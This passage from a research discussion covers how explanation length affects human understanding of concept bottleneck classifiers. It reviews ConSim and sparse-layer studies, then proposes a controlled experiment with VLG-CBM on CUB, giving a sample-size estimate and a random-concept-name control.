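A large pool of concepts can still produce short explanations. *ConSim* (2025) describes tests in which a language model, standing in for a human participant, tries to predict a classifier's output from an explanation. The tests covered pools of 3 to 500 concepts, and the best size was often very large. *ConSim* suggests this is because the explanations showed only the most important concepts. But such explanations can leave out most of what goes into a dense layer's decision, and people might not do as well with them as a language model does.

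### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared five weights per class with thirty while keeping the concept scores and accuracy the same, although accuracy often falls most between thirty weights and five. Wong and colleagues compared about 39 features with a dense layer, and Oikarinen and colleagues did the same with about 35 concepts. The other studies changed several things at once or didn't use a sparse final layer.

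VLG-CBM on CUB with the ResNet-18 would suit such an experiment, because its accuracy hardly drops at five weights per class. A sparse and a dense layer on the same concept scores would predict almost equally well, so any difference in understanding would come from the length of the lists. Participants would need to see the complete list of concepts and their contributions, for both correct and incorrect predictions. They could then predict which of two similar species the model chose, and separately judge whether it was right.

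If people predict about 64% of choices correctly, the experiment would need roughly 1,450 independent answers per layer to detect an improvement of 5 points, and more if each person gives several. It should also include a version that replaces the concept names with random words, because VLG-CBM's scores can identify a species without matching the concepts they are named after. If people did equally well with random words, they would be relying on the numbers and not on the concepts.
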